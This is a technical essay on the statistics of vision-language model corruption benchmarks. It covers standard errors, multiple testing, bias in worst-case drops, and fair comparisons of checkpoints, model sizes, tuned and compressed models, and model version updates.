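Testers also need people to answer a sample of the damaged questions. For VLM-RobustBench, 50 questions in each of the 133 settings would require 6,650 answers, a third of the number of versions that SCEval's annotators judged. Fifty answers per setting give only a rough estimate of human accuracy, but they would reveal any setting where most questions had become unanswerable. They would probably also settle what upsampling does to a picture.

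If testers discard items, they should state how many they discarded at each level and recalculate clean accuracy on the items they kept. Otherwise they compare accuracy on the clean questions with accuracy on an easier set of damaged ones, and a model can seem to improve as its input gets worse.

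## How much of a tail result is noise

Low-severity glass blur lowers Qwen3-VL-8B's MMBench score by 8.3 points. Another sample of MMBench questions would have given a different drop, perhaps 7 or 9.5 points. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Saxena and colleagues publish no standard errors, but readers can calculate them from the flip rates.

### The standard error of a drop

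Each harmful flip counts as 1, each helpful flip as −1 and every other question as 0. The drop *d* is the average of these numbers over *n* questions. If *h* is the rate of harmful flips and *g* the rate of helpful ones, then

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - d^2}{n}}$$

Under low glass blur, Qwen3-VL-8B has harmful flips on 10.6% of the questions. Its drop is 8.3 points, so it must have helpful flips on 2.3%. With the stated 869 questions,

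$$\sqrt{\frac{0.106 + 0.023 - 0.083^2}{869}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 6.0 to 10.6 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired standard error for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing one model's results on clean and damaged images. A reader with only the two accuracies, 90.2% and 81.9%, would have to treat them as separate samples, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. Pairing is more precise because most questions get the same result both times and add no noise.

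Applied to the average flip rates at each severity level, the formula gives the typical error for one checkpoint in one setting:

| | All flips (%) | Average drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 2.84 | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| MMBench, mid | 4.86 | 1.88 | 0.8 |
| MMBench, high | 8.11 | 4.55 | 1.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 3.90 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, mid | 5.51 | 0.89 | 1.3 |
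| MMMU-Pro, high | 7.29 | 1.65 | 1.5 |

These standard errors are calculated assuming 853 questions for MMBench and 324 for MMMU-Pro, the totals that fit the published percentages. The average high-severity drop is nearly five standard errors on MMBench but barely more than one on MMMU-Pro, where the average low-severity drop is less than half a standard error.

A catastrophic drop on MMMU-Pro is more than six standard errors from zero, so noise will hardly ever make a harmless setting look catastrophic. Noise affects Benign@Low much more, because its one-point limit is smaller than the standard error on MMMU-Pro. A corruption with no real effect at low severity would still exceed that limit about 16% of the time.

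The two-standard-error rule becomes unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower still in smaller tests. Both samples in VLM-RobustBench have more than 100 questions, but a typical low-severity setting on MMMU-Pro has only about 13 flips in total, so its interval is rough.

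Results for single subjects are much less reliable. MMMU-Pro covers 30 subjects, so each has about 11 questions if the 324 are evenly spread. Saxena and colleagues found art to be the most sensitive subject, with an average drop of 4.75 points across settings and models. A single art question that fails in about half of all cases could produce that figure. Testing more models in more settings wouldn't help, since they would all answer the same 11 questions.

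### Checking the number of questions

Five of the nine clean scores that Saxena and colleagues publish for MMMU-Pro can't come from the stated 532 questions, because no whole number of right answers produces them:

| MMMU-Pro | Published clean accuracy (%) | Closest result with 532 questions | Closest result with 324 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5 | 168 right (31.6) | 102 right (31.5) |
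| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2 | 187 right (35.2) | 114 right (35.2) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7 | 217 right (40.8) | 132 right (40.7) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.3 | 198 right (37.2) | 121 right (37.3) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0 | 218 right (41.0) | 133 right (41.0) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0 | 223 right (41.9) | 136 right (42.0) |
| Molmo2-4B | 31.8 | 169 right (31.8) | 103 right (31.8) |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 166 right (31.2) | 101 right (31.2) |
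| Gemma-3-12B | 33.0 | 176 right (33.1) | 107 right (33.0) |

All nine scores are consistent with a total of 324 questions. A search through every total up to 532 might find a match by luck, but the drops in score also fit 324. The published lists of the worst corruptions contain many drops of 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2 points, which are 4, 5, 6 and 7 questions out of 324. They contain no drops of 1.1, 1.3 or 1.7 points, which would also be possible with 532 questions.

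The evidence is even clearer for MMBench, because one table gives seven of Gemma's high-severity drops to two decimal places. All seven correspond to a whole number of questions if the total is 853, but none does if it is 869, the stated total.

Of the 532 MMMU-Pro questions, 208 seem to be missing, which makes every standard error on that set 28% larger than the stated sample would suggest. On MMBench the increase is only 1%. The cause is unknown, but it probably isn't replies that the scoring program couldn't read, because the number of those would differ from model to model, and the same total fits all nine checkpoints.

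The missing questions could also share a feature, such as having several images. The remaining 324 would then no longer represent the 30 subjects in the right proportions, and the standard error would not reflect that.

### Why the largest drop tends to be too large

A single measured drop is as likely to be too high as too low. The largest of many is different, because a setting is more likely to come out on top if chance has exaggerated its drop. If $\delta_s$ is the true drop in setting *s* and $e_s$ the chance error, then on average

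$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_s(\delta_s + e_s)\big] \;\ge\; \max_s \delta_s$$

The bias is easiest to calculate when no setting has any real effect. The largest of 42 independent errors is then about 2.2 standard errors above zero on average, and the largest of 133 about 2.6. If no corruption affected a model, its Worst@Low and worst-case drop would still be positive.

Qwen3-VL-4B has a Worst@Low of 2.8 points on MMMU-Pro. With a standard error near 1 point, noise alone would give about 2.2, so 2.8 isn't much larger than what a model with no weakness at low severity would get.

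The 42 errors aren't independent, however, because all the drops share one clean run, so a clean score that is off by chance shifts them together. Saxena and colleagues report Qwen3-VL-30B's worst drop on MMMU-Pro as 14.5 points in one table and 13.9 in another, and its Worst@Low as 7.4 in the first and 6.8 in the second. Both figures differ by 0.6 points, or two questions, which is the kind of shift that different clean scores would produce.

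An error that all settings share moves the whole list up or down but doesn't help one setting stand out. If every pair of errors has the correlation *ρ*, the expected maximum of *N* errors becomes

$$\text{standard error} \times m_N \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

where $m_N$ is the value for independent errors, such as 2.2 for 42 settings. When corruptions only reshuffle near-ties, half of the variance of each drop comes from the shared clean run, so *ρ* is 0.5 and the expected maximum falls from 2.2 points to about 1.5. Similar corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and shot noise, probably have more strongly correlated errors, which lowers it further. Altogether, noise would produce a Worst@Low of 2.8 or more somewhere between one time in ten and one time in three.

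The other checkpoints' results make it very unlikely that Qwen3-VL-4B's weakness is an accident, though on these numbers alone it could easily be one. On MMMU-Pro, glass blur is the worst low-severity corruption for all nine checkpoints (with one tie). If each checkpoint's worst corruption were drawn independently at random from the 42, all nine would agree about once in ten trillion tries. The checkpoints' errors are partly shared because they saw the same questions and the same corrupted images, but that is hardly enough to explain such agreement.

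Qwen3-VL-4B's clean score also seems to be too low by chance. The model scores higher on damaged images than on clean ones in 74.4% of the 133 settings, and a clean score that was one or two questions too low would explain most of these improvements. Its true loss to glass blur may therefore be larger than 2.8 points, even though the largest of many measured drops is usually an overestimate.

How much the largest measured drop overstates the true one depends on how many settings have drops close to the largest. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-4B has only two such settings, high upsampling and the high elastic transform. With standard errors of 1.7 points, the bias is at most about 1 point, which hardly matters for a drop of 26 points. But a bias of 1.5 points is more than half of a Worst@Low of 2.8.

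### What fixed seeds rule out

Saxena and colleagues found cases where the drop in performance shrinks as the damage to the pictures gets more severe. They write that these cases "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance", because a fixed seed determines the damage to each picture.

Fixed seeds make the results reproducible, but the questions are still a random sample. A different sampling seed would have drawn other questions and produced violations in other places.

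*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it needs wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

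The fixed seeds support a claim about these 324 questions with these particular damaged pictures. The claim that severity levels are a poor guide to what vision-language models find hard is about questions in general, so it has to allow for sampling error. (Someone interested only in the full MMBench could use slightly smaller errors, by about 10%, since the sample already contains a fifth of it.)

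The checkpoints always pick the most likely next word, but this doesn't remove the noise either. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The scores have a variance of 1/4 whether the model answers each question once at random according to its probabilities or always gives its more likely answer. In the second case, the answers don't change from run to run, so all of the variance comes from which questions are in the test.

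Sampling error could produce most of the violations on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect and there were no ties, five in six sequences would contain a violation. Even if every corruption truly caused the average drops on MMMU-Pro (0.42, 0.89 and 1.65 points at the three levels), roughly 60% of sequences would still contain one, given the standard errors in the table and a correlation of 0.5 between settings. The published rate is 56.1%.

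The same calculation gives only about 5% for MMBench, far below the published 30.2%. It is too simple for MMBench because it assigns every corruption the average drop, when a few corruptions cause most of the damage and many do almost nothing at any severity level. For those many, the order of scores across levels is close to random. The violation rate alone therefore can't show that severity levels are badly ordered on either question set. The glass blur pattern can show this for that corruption, because nearly all the checkpoints share the pattern on both sets.

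### Testing many drops at once

McNemar's test is the paired test for right and wrong answers. It ignores questions whose result stayed the same and calculates how likely a split between harmful and helpful flips at least as uneven as the observed one would be if both kinds were equally likely. Under low glass blur on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B has about 90 harmful flips and 20 helpful ones, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

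Running a significance test on 42 settings at the usual 5% level should produce about two false alarms even if no setting has an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%. VLM-RobustBench has 2,394 drops across its nine checkpoints and two question sets, so testing all of them at the same level would produce about 120 false alarms if there were no real effects.

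The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each of 42 results must reach 0.12%. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest and requires 5%/42 of the first, 5%/41 of the second and so on, stopping at the first that fails. (For SCEval, Kang and colleagues combine McNemar's test with this correction and with bootstrap intervals.)

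A correction can also reject real effects. Qwen3-VL-4B's drop of 2.8 points on MMMU-Pro is a net loss of nine questions. Even the most favourable split, nine harmful flips and no helpful ones, has a p-value of 0.39% under McNemar's test, which is above the corrected threshold. No setting on MMMU-Pro can pass with a net loss of fewer than 11 questions, or 3.4 points. Testing each drop separately also leaves out the agreement between checkpoints, which is the main evidence for an effect of glass blur.

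### Better estimates of the worst drop

Bootstrapping gives an error range for almost any summary. The tester randomly draws a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps each question with its answers in all settings to preserve the correlations between settings. They then recalculate every drop, note the largest, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for the average of a large test but makes an exception for complicated measures, and a maximum over 133 settings is one.

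However, the bootstrap doesn't remove the bias of a maximum, because it treats the measured drops as the truth, though they already contain noise, and then adds more. Suppose 42 settings have no real effect and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured maximum averages 2.2 points and the bootstrap maximum about 3.1. Subtracting this 0.9-point difference to correct for the bias still leaves 1.3 points, although the true maximum is zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in tests of up to 100 questions.

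A safer method is to choose the worst setting on one half of the questions and measure its drop on the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so luck in the first half doesn't carry over. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea on repeated runs to check that their worst questions weren't bad just by chance. Using half the questions raises the standard error by about 40%. The chosen setting also may not be the true worst, which would make the estimate somewhat low. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers part of the lost precision.

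Saxena and colleagues used only 20% of each question set in VLM-RobustBench, so the other 80% can serve as a second sample. Testing one checkpoint on the remaining 3,460 MMBench questions, once with clean images and once under high upsampling, would take 6,920 answers, about 6% of what the original test of that checkpoint required. It would measure the upsampling drop with a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 1.7. When the budget is limited, it is probably best to search many settings with few questions and then test the few worst settings precisely.

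Miller's planning formula shows how many questions a test needs. For a drop of size *δ*, an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% rate of false alarms, it becomes

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{h + g - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Given the low-severity flip rates on MMMU-Pro, detecting a 1-point drop takes about 3,100 questions, more than the 2,658 in the whole set. The 324 questions can reliably detect only drops of about 3 points or more, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The test is therefore much too coarse for a 1-point limit on "benign" settings.

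Testers can also reduce the noise without adding questions. Models answer VLM-RobustBench questions with a single letter, so a tester with access to the model's probabilities could record the probability of the right letter instead of whether the answer was right. In Miller's true/false example, this cuts the variance by two thirds. However, it measures something slightly different from accuracy, because a right answer scores lower when the model is less confident in it.

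The statistical models that Keller and colleagues recommend estimate each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. In NIST's comparison on a graduate-level science test, these statistical models gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than plain averages did, but they required more assumptions. A tester could extend them to corruptions by estimating each setting's result partly from similar settings and other checkpoints. The argument about glass blur is an informal version of this approach.

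### Failures that never appeared

If a setting produces no flips, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model may still have a small failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues point out the same fault in ordinary confidence intervals for accuracy, which shrink to zero width when a model gets every question right.

How much room follows from the chance of seeing no failures. If a model fails on a share *p* of all similar questions, it gets through *n* independent questions without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

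$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A setting with no harmful flips on 853 MMBench questions could have a true rate as high as 0.35%. On the 324 questions of MMMU-Pro, the upper limit is 0.9%. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 questions takes about 3,000 questions without a failure, and showing that it occurs less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 300 questions without a failure, these give slightly higher upper limits of 1.2 to 1.3%, because they allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one.

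A model's failure rate has to be well below the required limit for the model to have a good chance of passing a test that allows no failures. Suppose a buyer wants proof that failures are rarer than 1% and asks for 300 questions with no failures. A model with a true rate of 0.5% meets the requirement but passes the test only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a rate of about 0.035%. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a model that meets the requirement.

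The questions must also be independent. Ten noisy copies of one photograph give less information than ten different photographs, since a model that can read one copy can probably read the rest. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error was three times what it would be if the questions were treated as independent. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

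The rule also doesn't apply to the list of corruptions, because Saxena and colleagues chose the 133 settings by hand instead of drawing them at random from everything that can happen to a picture. If a model has no catastrophic drop in those settings, that doesn't show that its failure rate is below 3/133, or 2.3%, among all the kinds of damage it could meet.

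## Comparing checkpoints

A fair comparison between two checkpoints changes nothing except the checkpoint. In a corruption benchmark, testers have to hold six things fixed:

| What to hold fixed | In VLM-RobustBench | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The same 20% sample for all | Give one checkpoint easier questions |
| Damaged images | A random seed calculated from each question's number | Give one checkpoint luckier noise |
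| Prompt | The same wording for the nine main checkpoints | Let one checkpoint reason before it answers |
| Decoding | The most likely next word, up to 2,048 tokens | Add randomness, or cut off long replies |
| Answer extraction | The letter must match the answer key | Count right answers in the wrong format as errors |
| Image preprocessing | Not described | Show one checkpoint a smaller or cropped picture |

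Answer extraction is easy to get wrong when models phrase their answers differently. In *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues found that tuned models replied in full sentences, such as "There are two bike handles" when the answer key said "2". Exact matching counted these replies as errors and made the tuned models look weaker than they were. Adding an instruction to answer with a single word or short phrase fixed most of the problem.

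Preprocessing is harder to match because each model comes with its own resizing software. A tester can send every model the same file and let that software run, which compares the models as people use them. Or the tester can first resize all the images to a size that no model's software changes, which comes closer to comparing the weights alone. Both choices are reasonable, but they can give different results for a corruption such as upsampling.

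A matched test shows which checkpoint does better on these questions, but it can show why only if the checkpoints differ in a single known way, such as one extra stage of training.

### Thinking and direct models

In the MMMU-Pro results of Saxena and colleagues, the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B have catastrophic drops in 35 of 266 settings (13.2%), while the instruction-tuned, or "direct", versions of the same two models have none. The rate for all direct Qwen3-VL models is 1.3%, but all five of their catastrophic drops come from the 30B model, which has no thinking counterpart in the test.

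This makes thinking look very fragile, but the accuracy that remains tells a different story:

| MMMU-Pro | 4B direct | 4B thinking | 8B direct | 8B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 31.5 | 43.5 | 35.2 | 50.0 |
| Mean drop over 133 settings (points) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Mean accuracy over 133 settings (%) | 32.0 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| Worst drop (points) | 7.4 | 19.1 | 9.0 | 23.1 |
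| Accuracy in the worst setting (%) | 24.1 | 24.4 | 26.2 | 26.9 |

The 4B model's worst drop is 7.4 points when it answers directly and 19.1 points with thinking, but both versions score about 24% in their worst settings (78 and 79 of 324 questions correct, respectively). The thinking version drops more because it starts 12 points higher. Averaged over all the settings, it scores 9 points higher than the direct version.

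A report has to show both the drop in accuracy and the accuracy that remains. If it gave only the drops, buyers would tend to favour the direct model, which is never clearly better here. The remaining accuracy alone would not show them that strong upsampling removes nearly all the benefit of the slower, more expensive thinking model.

The direct 4B model also scores 24.4% with no image, so the worst corruptions may remove whatever either version gets from the picture. Checking this would require the thinking models' accuracy without images, which Saxena and colleagues don't report. It could well be higher than 24.4%, since a model that reasons can rule out more of the ten options from the text. If so, the thinking models would do worse with the damaged pictures than with no pictures.

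Besides thinking, the two versions also differ in their weights, and the thinking models choose their words partly at random (at a temperature of 0.6) and may write up to 8,192 tokens. If a distorted picture makes a thinking model reason until it reaches that limit, the model never gives an answer letter and the question counts as wrong. Counting the cut-off replies in each setting would show how often this happens.

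Saxena and colleagues also ran the 4B and 8B models with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. This is a cleaner test if the weights are the same as those of the direct models, as they appear to be. With reasoning, the 8B model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro rises from 35.2% to 42.0% on clean images, and its mean accuracy on damaged images rises from 34.7% to 38.9%. The 4B model barely improves on clean images, from 31.5% to 32.1%, and falls from 32.0% to 30.8% on damaged ones. That drop is about four questions, so it may be chance, but reasoning clearly doesn't protect these models from damaged images as it protected language models from irrelevant text. Reasoning can't restore details missing from an image, though it may help a model ignore a distraction or catch an arithmetic error.

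On MMBench, thinking changes little. The matched count of catastrophic drops is 11 for the thinking models and 9 for the direct ones, and all four models score about 60 to 62% under strong upsampling.

### Trends with size

Saxena and colleagues tested whether larger models cope better with damage. Within each family, they fitted a straight line to the mean drop against the logarithm of the number of weights. The slope is the change in the drop, in points, for a tenfold increase in size. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1.

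| Family | Sizes tested | MMBench slope (R²) | MMMU-Pro slope (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 3 | −0.38 (0.17) | +2.95 (1.00) |
| InternVL3.5 | 3 | −1.44 (0.89) | −0.94 (0.12) |
| Molmo2 | 2 | −1.00 (1.00) | −1.66 (1.00) |

Molmo2 has a perfect fit on both question sets because it has only two models, and a straight line can always pass through two points. The slopes come from differences of about 0.3 points on MMBench and 0.5 on MMMU-Pro, or roughly two questions each. The models also differ only twofold in size, so a slope for a tenfold increase extrapolates far beyond the data.

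Three points are hardly better. If size had no effect and the mean drops varied at random around a common value, three of them would still give an R² of 0.89 or more about 22% of the time:

$$P(R^2 \ge c) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{c}$$

(This assumes normally distributed errors.) The InternVL3.5 trend on MMBench is therefore quite compatible with no trend.

The steepest slope, for Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro, depends on how one counts the weights. Counting only the 3 billion that the 30B model uses for each token changes the slope from about +3 to about −2.3 and lowers R² to 0.15. Neither count is obviously right, since the unused weights store knowledge but don't help process that token.

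The 30B model gains far more from the images than the 4B model does, so damaging them can lower its accuracy more. Its mean accuracy over the damaged settings is still higher, at 38.6% against 32.0% for the 4B model. Even with the usual count, then, the positive slope doesn't mean that large models handle damaged images worse.

A convincing size trend would need models of more sizes, all trained on the same data by the same method and spanning much more than a twofold range. The nine checkpoints don't meet these conditions, but they do show that a larger model isn't automatically safer, so size can't substitute for testing.

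### Shared failures and failures of one family

High upsampling is the worst setting on MMBench for all nine direct checkpoints and both thinking ones. Switching among these models wouldn't avoid the problem, so a company whose software enlarges pictures this way would do better to change the software. A failure that every model shares can also come from the test itself, for instance if the test program crops the enlarged pictures.

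Failures that vary between families are more useful for choosing a model. Saxena and colleagues give high-severity results for all four families on eight corruptions:

| MMBench drop, high severity (points) | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma-3-12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| Elastic transform | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
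| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Solarising | 9.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 9.0 |
| Downsampling | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 11.8 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 13.8 |

Part of the gap between Gemma and Qwen3-VL under shot noise reflects Gemma's larger losses in general, since it averages 14.7 points over the eight corruptions and Qwen3-VL 11.8. To find weaknesses specific to a family, one can subtract what its general level and the corruption's general level would predict:

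$$\text{excess}_{f,k} = d_{f,k} - \left(\bar d_f + \bar d_k - \bar d\right)$$

Here $d_{f,k}$ is family *f*'s drop under corruption *k*, $\bar d_f$ is the family's average, $\bar d_k$ is the corruption's average and $\bar d$ is the average of the whole table. The predicted drop for Gemma under shot noise is 14.7 + 9.0 − 13.8 = 9.9 points, so its excess is 3.0 points. Molmo2 has an excess of 3.1 points under upsampling, so part of its drop is specific to that family even though all the models fail under upsampling.

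A weakness is characteristic of a model family if it recurs across the family's models. All three InternVL3.5 models lose about 11 to 14 points under strong shot noise, so it is fairly safe to attribute this weakness to the family. The test includes only one Gemma checkpoint, so its loss may be specific to that checkpoint.

Listing only the worst setting for each model can easily create differences between model families that aren't there. On MMMU-Pro, the published list gives the elastic transform for all three Qwen3-VL models, zoom blur for all three InternVL3.5 models, and upsampling for Molmo2 and Gemma. But in the detailed results, the worst setting is a tie for all three Qwen3-VL models and for Gemma, and the list gives whichever tied corruption comes first in the alphabet. For InternVL3.5-14B, zoom blur is worst by a single question.

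### Base and tuned models

Comparing a base model with its tuned version comes closer to isolating one cause. Mireku and colleagues compared four such pairs in a CVPR 2026 workshop paper. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression at three severity levels to images in small samples from four question sets. For each pair, they divided the tuned model's errors on the damaged images by the base model's, so a value below 1 counts as better robustness for the tuned model.

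The results point in both directions. However, like mean Corruption Error, this ratio partly reflects clean accuracy. Dividing the errors on clean images in the same way shows how much this matters:

| Pair | Difference in training | Error ratio, clean images | Error ratio, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Instruction tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Example replies and human feedback | 0.69 | 0.90 |
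| InternVL2.5-2B | Preference tuning | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Listed as Gemma-3-7B | Example replies and human feedback | 1.22 | 1.19 |

The last column is the published result, and the clean ratios are calculated from the published accuracies, averaged over the four question sets. The pairs rank in the same order in both columns. Tuned Qwen2-VL makes about half as many errors as its base model on clean images but 64% as many on damaged ones, so its relative advantage shrinks under damage. Its apparent gain in robustness is therefore mostly a gain in clean accuracy.

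The base models' trouble following instructions also makes the comparison harder to interpret. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, the untuned Gemma-3-4B scores 2% and the tuned version scores 62%. Mireku and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap reflects the ability to answer in the requested form. They consider the InternVL2.5 pair the cleanest comparison because both models had already been trained on example replies, and only one then went through preference tuning (training on which of two replies is better). For that pair, the ratio ranges from 0.83 on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their positions, to 1.42 on MMBench.

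These differences rest on very few questions. Mireku and colleagues report using 50 per set for InternVL2.5 and 10 for the other pairs, and warn that differences of 10 points are within the noise. The InternVL2.5 sets may also have had only 10 questions, because all 24 accuracies listed for damaged GQA images are exact multiples of 10%, which would be very unlikely with 50 questions. In that case, the tuned model's 30-point lead under mild defocus blur amounts to three questions, and its 20-point deficit under strong blur to two.

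The study is useful mainly as a design that others could repeat with at least 500 questions per condition, the minimum Mireku and colleagues recommend. It doesn't settle whether instruction tuning or preference tuning makes a model more or less sensitive to damaged images.

### Compressed models

To run a model on a phone or a small computer, developers often choose a smaller model or store each weight with fewer bits. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 4-bit weights, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many weights, at 16 bits each. On 100 questions that both models had answered correctly with clean images, each lost 3 points under a moderate Gaussian blur. The 95% interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the models.

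The models differ in size, precision and architecture all at once. Erol therefore added two models in 16 bits to separate the effects:

| Model | Precision | Clean (%) | Blurred (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16-bit | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4-bit | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16-bit | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16-bit | 81 | 77 | 4 |

In the second and third rows, the 4-bit model appears 3 points more sensitive to blur than the 16-bit version. Erol attributes this to 4-bit storage, but the way the questions were chosen is a simpler explanation. Erol kept only questions that the 4-bit model had answered correctly, so it starts at 100% and blur could only lower its score, while the 16-bit version could gain correct answers as well as lose them. With blurred images, both versions of the 7B model get 97% right, which gives no sign that 4-bit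 storage does any harm.

Choosing the questions before seeing any model's answers would avoid this problem. If a tester wants only questions that the models can answer, a third model outside the comparison can select them.

Equal losses to blur also don't make two models equally reliable. When Erol asked whether it was true that a visible object was *not* shown, the 4-bit Qwen correctly said no in 86% of cases on one image set and SmolVLM2 in none. (Some of that gap may come from SmolVLM2's difficulty with following a complicated question.)

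### New versions of a model

Developers replace models often, and a version with higher average accuracy can still fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied this for language models. They measure the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong:

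$$\text{regression rate} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right})$$

This is a harmful flip caused by an update rather than by damaged input. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Sheng and Lu tested six updates of open models, five of them with 7 to 9 billion weights and within one family. Their protocol is a good example for other comparisons. Both versions always picked the most likely next token and had the same limit on reply length, and Qwen3's thinking mode was off. Sheng and Lu left out replies that reached the limit, since a cut-off answer would look like a regression.

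On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, each old version had 43 to 125 right answers that could be compared, and the new version got 10 to 17 of those tasks wrong. Dividing the fewest failures by the most tasks (10 of 125) shows that the regression rate was at least 8% for every update within a family. On MBPP, another programming set, the same calculation gives at least 6%. Each version answered each task only once, so some of these failures are probably on tasks where the result could have gone either way.

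Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that a particular answer would get worse after an update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same text often helped. No sign worked best for every update. They suggest sending high-risk questions back to the old model, which requires keeping both models running.

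The regression rate can depend as much on the prompt as on the update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text is relevant to a search. After an update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one established prompt and 11.5% with another that used a scoring rubric. A company therefore has to test an update with its own prompt.

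Neither study damaged the inputs, but the same measure works for any type of corruption. A tester can count the questions that the old version answers correctly with the damaged image and the new version doesn't. This is better than comparing how far each version's accuracy drops from clean to damaged images, because that drop can grow even when the model does no worse on damaged images. If an update raises accuracy by 5 points on clean images and doesn't change it on blurred ones, the drop grows by 5 points.

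Corruption tests struggle to keep up with model releases. Google released Gemini Flash versions 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months, between May and September 2026. New tests keep appearing, though. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026) tests reasoning models on 20 kinds of image damage, mostly at five severity levels. *BRUCE* (August 2026) applies blur, low contrast, cropping and rotation to scientific questions, and also spreads damage across a picture in steps from one side. The largest drop in the expanded version of VLM-RobustBench is still about 34 points, so none of the models Saxena and colleagues added did noticeably worse than the original nine.

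A team that can't repeat a full benchmark for each release can use a short test. Running all 4,329 MMBench questions with clean images, with no image and in the five worst known settings takes about 30,000 answers, while running the full list of settings on 853 questions takes about 115,000. The short test would measure a drop like those under strong upsampling with a standard error of about 0.8 points, but it can't detect a weakness that first appears in the new version. Occasionally running the full list on a small sample would cover that risk.

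### A results table for two checkpoints

Suppose a team uses Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct and is considering the 8B version. Most of what it needs fits in one table:

| MMBench, 853 questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 88.4 ± 1.1 | 90.2 ± 1.0 |
| Accuracy with no image (%) | 40.2 ± 1.7 | 42.0 ± 1.7 |
| Mean accuracy over 133 settings (%) | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| Worst setting | High upsampling | High upsampling |
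| Accuracy in that setting (%) | 62.1 ± 1.7 | 60.0 ± 1.7 |
| Drop in that setting (points) | 26.3 ± 1.7 | 30.2 ± 1.7 |
| Harmful and helpful flips in that setting (%) | 29.2 and 2.9 | 32.4 and 2.2 |
| Average of the 3 largest drops (points) | 21.7 | About 24 |
| Settings that cost more than 10 points | 3 | 6 |
| Settings that cost more than 10% of clean accuracy | 5 | 7 |
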